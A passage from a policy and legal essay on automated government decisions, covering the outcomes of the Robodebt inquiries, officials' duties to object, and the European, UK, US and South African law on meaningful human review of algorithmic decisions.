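The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and in a sealed chapter it referred individuals to the police, the anti-corruption commission and other bodies. RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* quotes Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, as finding it remarkable how far public servants had been prepared to go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The Goulburn Post reports that she also criticised ministers, finding that Alan Tudge had used the media to discourage criticism of the scheme and that Christian Porter should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it held.

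The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) examined 16 current and former public servants, including agency heads, and found that 12 had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in total. Forty-two of the breaches involved a lack of care and diligence, and ten involved a lack of honesty or integrity. Two former agency heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches, according to ACOSS, a welfare organisation.

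The penalties were much lighter than one would expect from these numbers. Four people who still worked for the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. A fifth retired before the agency could impose one. The law did not allow sanctions against people who had left, although APSC thought that several of them might have lost their jobs if they had still been employed. For five years, these former employees must disclose the finding if asked when they apply for public service work. The royal commission had recommended a formal disciplinary declaration against such people. Parliament changed the law in August 2024 to confirm that the commissioner could investigate former agency heads, but when APSC reported that September, there was still no way to sanction them.

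The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first refused to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it. The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reports that NACC said in June 2024 that an investigation "would not add value in the public interest". NACC opened one in April 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, did not act corruptly. The royal commission had referred Morrison for allowing cabinet to be misled, but NACC blamed his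 departments' shortcomings for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading.

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Some of the most important admissions came from its own investigation, and a criminal court could not have used them. The rest of the evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. People will say more if a court cannot use their answers against them, so a public that wants to know how a scheme went wrong may have to accept fewer convictions. The government announced in March 2026 that every investigation arising from the royal commission had finished.

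The state, and so taxpayers, paid for the redress. After a first class action, the government refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2022 claimants received about A$112 million in compensation. Their lawyers appealed in 2024 because the royal commission had uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026), an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than twelve years after Taylor wrote to her supervisor.

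SBS News puts the total cost of the class actions to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion. According to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023), it had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million by the time of the royal commission's report, a loss of A$565 million excluding the later compensation.

Thompson's approach worked reasonably well in one respect, since the investigators examined each person's conduct and reached different conclusions about different people. But counting from the proposal's drafting in 2014-15, more than eight years passed between the first warnings and the first sanctions, and by then many of the people with the most authority had left. The APSC also saw very senior officials blame their peers, their superiors and their junior staff. They could try to use others as what Elish calls a crumple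 zone, but the royal commission's access to documents made this harder.

### What codes of conduct ask

Taylor did what most professional codes would call for. Social Work England's *Professional Standards* require social workers to draw on several sources of information, record how they reach decisions, and challenge systems and processes where necessary. Under the National Association of Social Workers' *Code of Ethics*, social workers in the United States should not let an employer's policies or orders interfere with ethical practice. Australian public servants must act with care and diligence, and must follow their superiors' directions, provided those directions are lawful and reasonable.

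These duties differ depending on whether an official doubts one score or the whole system. Suppose a caseworker sees a high risk score for a family and finds that the system has counted another family's arrests. She should question the score, record what she found, and override the score if she has the power. If she can't, she should ask a supervisor before anybody acts on it. She should also report the mistake, because overriding one score doesn't stop the system from confusing other families' records.

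If she merely thinks the model gives too much weight to old referrals, she has weaker grounds for departing from it. She may know less than its designers about what predicts harm, and an official who replaces every policy she dislikes with her own is abusing her discretion. She can still record her objection and ask for evidence. Refusal is appropriate when an instruction is unlawful or would cause serious harm that she cannot otherwise prevent. Taylor's objection was of this kind, since the procedure required staff to raise a debt despite their evidence that it did not exist.

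The British *Civil Service Code* requires officials to resign if they have raised a concern and still feel unable to carry out an instruction. Resigning spares an official from acting against her conscience, but it also removes the person most likely to object next time. An agency might do better to let her hand over the task while somebody independent examines her concern, provided no claimant is harmed in the meantime.

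Professional duties can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Some officials the APSC investigated said that obligations to their profession, such as law or accountancy, had prevented them from acting on concerns about Robodebt. The taskforce found no case in which those obligations conflicted with the public service code. For example, a government lawyer has to keep a client's confidences but can still tell the client that a scheme is unlawful.

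### Whether officials can afford to object

An official needs time to question a score. Suppose she handles 40 cases in an eight-hour day, at 12 minutes each, and two of the algorithm's recommendations are wrong. She doesn't know which two, so she spends an extra half-hour on each of six suspicious cases. This takes three hours, so she finishes 25 cases instead of 40. If her manager counts only finished cases, nobody will see the two mistakes she prevented. A code of ethics that requires diligence is of little use unless the manager lowers the target.

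Senior officials made a similar argument about their own work on Robodebt. One received an average of 4,000 emails a month, or about 190 every working day, which would take more than three hours to read at a minute each. The APSC accepted that nobody could absorb so much, but it did not accept this as an excuse for failing to examine the scheme's legality. Senior officials' greater authority justifies treating them differently from caseworkers. A caseworker must accept the workload her manager sets, whereas a senior official can delegate, postpone a launch or tell the minister that the timetable is impossible.

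Fear is harder to measure, but several officials described workplaces that were hostile to criticism, where colleagues saw objections as delays. Leon said that she lost her post two weeks after acting to stop the scheme, under a government that "did not welcome frank and fearless advice", according to Information Age's *Failure of government*. This is her own account, and the APSC found that she had breached the code herself. Still, an ambitious official who studied Robodebt could reasonably conclude that objecting was risky at the time, while going along led at worst to a demotion years later, and to no penalty for those who left.

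Automation also makes refusal by front-line staff less effective. If Centrelink had needed staff to work out each debt, enough refusals could have slowed the scheme. Once software sent the notices, Taylor could have refused to work on any of them and the next 20,000 would still have gone out on time. Front-line officials therefore depend more on being able to reach somebody who can stop the system, and the duty to refuse falls more heavily on the designers, lawyers and managers without whom the system could not start.

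The royal commission recommended that front-line staff help design new programmes and that managers have a process for answering their feedback. APSC would let staff raise concerns outside their usual chain of command, including concerns that fall short of the legal definition of wrongdoing. An agency could add a deadline for written replies and publish the number overdue, so that nobody could later mistake silence for approval. It should also not count time spent on these concerns against staff targets. To test the arrangement, it could plant a serious error in a test system, as it would to test its reviewers, and measure how long the first report takes to reach somebody with the power to switch the system off.

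## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

Under European data protection law, a decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. The stop on a woman's rent money may count as solely automated, even though an official approved it after two minutes and would probably say that she made the decision herself. If it does, the woman has rights that she would not have against an official's decision.

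### When is a decision solely automated?

In 1978, France passed an early version of the rule, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed somebody's behaviour solely on automated processing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea from there to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person, such as the refusal of a social benefit, or a similarly significant effect.

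Europe's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that an agency cannot escape Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the computer proposes, because a token review does not count. They also read the Article as a prohibition, so it binds an agency even if nobody complains. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change that reading. The *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a proposal to amend the GDPR, was still under negotiation in June 2026.

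The prohibition has three exceptions. An agency may fully automate a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. A public body will usually need such a law, and the GDPR requires that law to protect the person's rights.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR to scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have owed the woman a useful explanation, because SCHUFA would have said that it had decided nothing and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

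The same reasoning applies to a public office that buys risk scores from a supplier, but the court did not say how strongly an office must draw on them for the ruling to apply. In the SCHUFA case, lenders refused almost everybody with a poor score. The caseworkers in Douglas County, who seldom changed a decision because of a score, would be well outside the ruling if European law applied to them. Kentucky's bail recommendations would be harder to classify, because they influenced judges' decisions but judges still often overrode them. Most agencies could not tell whether the ruling would cover them, because they do not record what officials would have decided without the score.

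The largest penalty so far under these rules went to a company, Uber. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority acted on complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review. Uber says it will appeal. The fine is 300 times the same regulator's fine on the Dutch tax authority in the childcare benefits scandal. The offences were different, but the GDPR also lets a company's fine rise with its turnover, so public bodies probably worry less about being fined.

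### What counts as meaningful involvement?

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A British agency may now let software make most significant decisions alone if the agency gives people the means to challenge them. Stricter conditions still apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as the health records used to decide a disability benefit claim.

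The legal test in Article 22A is whether a decision involved "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Police forces have parallel rules in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Those rules cover only decisions with an adverse effect, whereas Article 22A also covers approvals.

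The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published in March, gives the most detailed account of what a reviewer has to do. The reviewer should look at the decision while it can still be changed, and she should have the authority to change it. She should understand the system's logic and limits and take account of the data behind its output. She has to do this for every decision that the agency wants to treat as made by an official. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement.

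By these criteria, the woman who lost her rent money has a good argument that the computer made the decision. The official acted in time and had the power to reject the match, but never opened the file that showed a different address. A colleague who opened the file in the next case would have made a human decision, even with the same software and target. The ICO accepts that one process can produce both kinds of decision. Its *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, describes a manager who weighs up the successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score.

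The draft sensibly sets no minimum time for a review, since some files take a minute to read and others an hour, but this lets an agency assume that its own two-minute reviews are enough. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently. Ministers could settle the matter under Article 22D, which lets them specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful.

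Another part of the draft may exclude some harmful systems. Under it, a system takes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it merely applies a rule that people have set. ICO gives the harmless example of a shop's software that rejects certain payment cards. But an agency could argue that Robodebt's averaging formula was also just a rule that officials had chosen in advance. That argument might fail because the scheme analysed each claimant's income, but the final guidance should rule it out.

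That guidance does not seem to have appeared yet. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is marked as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

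LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, explains that human review determines whether a decision is solely automated under British law, and that data protection law may also require agencies to provide it. Adding meaningful review should improve a decision, but it also removes the affected person from the safeguards in Articles 22A to 22D. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that she may keep similar rights under other laws. But if the review only just counts as meaningful, she could end up with a poor review and fewer ways to challenge the decision. Courts therefore have good reason to apply the test strictly, especially since people often fail to catch a system's errors even when they try.

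### What must an overseer be able to do?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system and the people who oversee it, whether or not an official takes the final decision. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits or to examine asylum claims.

Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company or agency that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The article also lists what these people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

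| Ability under Article 14 | What it might mean in a benefit office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The official knows that the model has no hospital records. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept a flag too readily. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 12 out of 20 is not a 60 per cent chance of fraud. |
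| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can pay a flagged claim. |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | She, or somebody she can reach, can halt the letters before they go out. |

Article 26 requires the deployer, the body that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who objected to Robodebt, had the competence, but neither she nor anyone who answered her emails used the authority to stop the notices.

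Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They welcome the attention but criticise the Act for making the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of the bias. The bias occurs in the deployer's office, and its causes include motivation and the organisation of work as well as screen design. A provider can add a warning to every score but has no control over how much time the official has to consider it.

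The Act also requires only awareness of the bias, not evidence that awareness makes officials rely less on wrong output. Article 26's duty to support overseers could be read as including a duty to give them enough time, but this is not explicit in the text, and lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

Enforcement would be difficult too. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased official would have decided, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can establish this in many cases. They propose that the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would help, but agencies could also test their reviewers with planted errors and report how many they caught, so that regulators would not need to reconstruct anyone's state of mind.

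None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is separate from the proposal on the GDPR, explains that the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The official text on EUR-Lex gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the listed high-risk uses. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefit office that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for almost three years before Articles 14 and 26 applied.

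The same measure weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take steps to help staff develop that knowledge. The stated reason is the burden on smaller firms, which seems a poor reason to relax the duty for a tax authority.

The Act also covers only AI, which, according to its preamble, excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's formula. In Europe, protection against a similar scheme comes from data protection law and the older rules of administrative law.

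### May an agency automate discretion at all?

Germany has the clearest rule on when a human must decide. Since 2017 it has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only when they involve no discretion, as Ferrari Zumbini notes in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, which compares many legal systems. A German agency may let software calculate a tax bill but not decide alone whether a family's hardship justifies an exception. The rule still allows software to recommend an answer to an official who nearly always accepts it.

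English law has no such ban, but it has an older rule against fettering discretion. An authority with discretion may not bind itself in advance to decide every case of a certain kind in the same way. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the Board could give grants towards the cost of new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the Board to have such a policy, and even a fairly precise rule, so long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

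A threshold in a risk model is a policy like the £25 limit. Under the *British Oxygen* rule, an agency could have software refuse late claims as its normal practice, provided that claimants could explain themselves to someone willing to make an exception. The agency would act unlawfully if the software discarded a claimant's explanation or if officials had instructions never to depart from the result. Articles 22A to 22D did not repeal this rule, so an agency could comply with them and still lose in court.

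The rule does not obviously require a human listener. If software could read the explanation and change the result, the agency's lawyers might argue that the agency had kept an open mind. English judges developed the rule for ministers and their officials, and may well insist on an official where the statute gives the decision to one. Until a court rules on the point, an agency that relied on software alone would be taking a legal risk.

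European law adds a duty to examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, known as the duty of care. The Court of Justice stated it in a 1991 case in which the Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The European Commission refused because a group of experts had advised that European manufacturers made an equivalent. The Commission always followed the group's advice because it had no other source of information, but the group's members did not necessarily know anything about the scientific work in question. The court held the refusal invalid.

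The judgment predates modern risk models, but its reasoning fits them well. An authority that always follows its adviser has to make sure the adviser is competent to judge the particular case. If an office follows a model's recommendation in 99 cases out of 100, it should at least be able to show that somebody has tested the model on cases like the ones it decides. The official does not need to understand the model's arithmetic, just as the Commission did not have to understand electron optics.

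The court also said in the microscope case that the authority must hear the person and give adequate reasons. Ferrari Zumbini finds that legal systems have kept the duty to give reasons for automated decisions and made it more demanding. Dutch courts, for example, require authorities to disclose the data and assumptions used in a calculation. An official who signs a refusal must therefore be able to find out which assumptions about the claimant were built into the system's result. The officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could not do this.

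*State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case that Green criticises, raised the same problem in criminal sentencing. Eric Loomis had admitted driving off in somebody else's car and fleeing from the police, and the judge who sent him to prison mentioned his high score on a commercial tool called COMPAS. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because the company kept its method a trade secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments but ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also include a warning about its weaknesses, including the secrecy of the method and doubts about its treatment of minority offenders.

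These limits leave the discretion with the judge in law, but they are less effective in practice because a judge swayed by a score can nearly always find other factors to cite. Under the ruling, the defence can appeal a sentence if the judge names no factor except the score.

All these rules assume that each decision is made either by an official or by a machine. Administrative lawyers traditionally distinguish "binding" decisions, in which the law dictates the result, from discretionary ones, and the German rule depends on that distinction. Ferrari Zumbini considers this distinction inadequate and proposes dividing decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones. One reason is that a decision can look binding to the clerk who applies it even though the algorithm's designers exercised discretion.

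The proposal would give hybrid decisions their own legal category. They need one because an agency can now move a case from the strictest rules to much looser ones by adding an official. But the category would be very broad, covering both a caseworker who glances at a score and then visits the family and a referee who signs a ruling that software drafted. The caseworker's decision needs hardly any extra protection, while the referee's needs nearly as much as a fully automated one. Lawmakers would do better to base the duties on how much the official relied on the output. They would then have to decide how much reliance is too much, a question the Court of Justice left open in SCHUFA.

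### What can the person affected demand?

She can ask for an explanation. The Court of Justice set out what this involves in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency could not meet this duty by sending her a complicated formula, but it might do so by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to put the claim to a court or regulator, and could not use it to refuse an answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave the agency four weeks to comply.

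An answer of the kind the court suggested can tell a claimant exactly what to correct, as in "We would have approved your claim if our records had not shown a second address." It can also expose a fault in the decision that she could not correct herself. If a British claimant learned that the department's fraud model would have passed her request had she been 44 instead of 45, she could take that answer to a lawyer. But the answer could mislead if the decision depended on a combination of facts, since changing any one of them alone might make no difference.

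Some countries let people see the program itself. In France, an authority must tell people when it has used an algorithm in an individual decision, and on request it must disclose the rules and even the source code. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2025 that Civio, a non-profit organisation, could have the source code of BOSCO, the program that decides who gets a social subsidy. Code is more useful to an organisation like Civio than to a claimant, but the organisation can use it to find a mistake that affects thousands of people. On paper, Chinese law gives people similar rights to information, but Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had used them in court to learn about a public authority's algorithm.

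The rights under Article 22 do not help much when an official was meaningfully involved. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It entitles a person to a clear explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously harmed her, even if an official made it.

She can also ask for a person to look at the case again. *Rights of the data subject*, the relevant chapter of the UK's data protection regulation, lists four safeguards for solely automated decisions. The agency must inform her about the decision, let her respond, provide human intervention if she asks for it, and let her contest the result. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns agencies not to confuse this later review with the human involvement that stops a decision from counting as solely automated.

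| | Human involvement | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the decision takes effect | After the software has decided |
| In which cases | Every case that the agency treats as an official's decision | Cases in which the person asks |
| Legal effect | The decision is not solely automated, so these safeguards do not apply | An official may change the decision |

The agency must act on a request within a month, or within three if the case is complex. That is reasonable for a dispute over a licence, but a claimant whose rent money has stopped could lose her home in the meantime. An agency that automates such decisions should continue the payment until an official has looked at the case, although the draft guidance does not require this.

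The ICO also tells agencies to watch how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may mean that the system is faulty. Very few changes can be just as worrying. In South Africa, groups challenging the automated system behind the Social Relief of Distress grant say that it wrongly excludes people 33 per cent of the time and that 99 per cent of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These figures come from one side in a lawsuit. But if a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly refused, and one appeal in a hundred succeeded, appeals would have corrected at most about 3 per cent of the mistakes, and a manager who looked only for frequent changes would conclude that the system was working well.

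The grant pays R370, or about US$23, a month to people with almost no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that under regulations of April 2022, people could apply only online, and the result of automated checks was often treated as final. The system searched government databases and applicants' bank accounts, and could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for a relative. Appeals were also online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The article attributes the fall to the new application process, but does not separate wrongful refusals from correct ones.

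In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income threshold with the cost of living. The court relied on the rights to equality and social security, so it did not need a rule like Article 22 on automated decisions. This may be the better approach in such cases, because a right to human involvement would not have helped the people who were refused. As with Robodebt's formula, an official told to apply the same rule would have refused the same people.

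The government appealed. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026 the judges asked whether the online system unfairly shut out people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The Treasury replied that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. About eight million people currently receive it. The dispute about money is mostly over how many people should qualify, and an office that takes applications in person would cost far less than the expansion. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as a friend of the court, argues that automation without safeguards can be harmful and discriminatory, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). On 25 November the parties were still waiting for the judgment, and the government had delayed its plan for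 a permanent basic income scheme because of it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The rules for federal agencies come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. It must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, but a senior official in each can waive the requirements.

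The memorandum replaced a stricter one from 2024, which had also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human alternative. Losing the notice matters more than losing the opt-out, because a person who doesn't know that software influenced the decision has little reason to ask for a review of what it did.

The memorandum does not bind states or counties, so it does not cover Allegheny County's screening tool or the software Michigan uses to look for errors in food stamp claims. People there depend on state law, the rules of each federal programme and the Constitution, which forbids states to take away benefits without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could end a family's welfare payments. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the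 law and the evidence at the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision. A hearing officer who simply adopted a score that the family had never seen could hardly meet these requirements.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits are ended. It told judges to weigh the importance of what the person could lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. An automated system lowers the cost of deciding but may raise the risk of error, so a state defending its use of one without a prior hearing should know how often the system is wrong.
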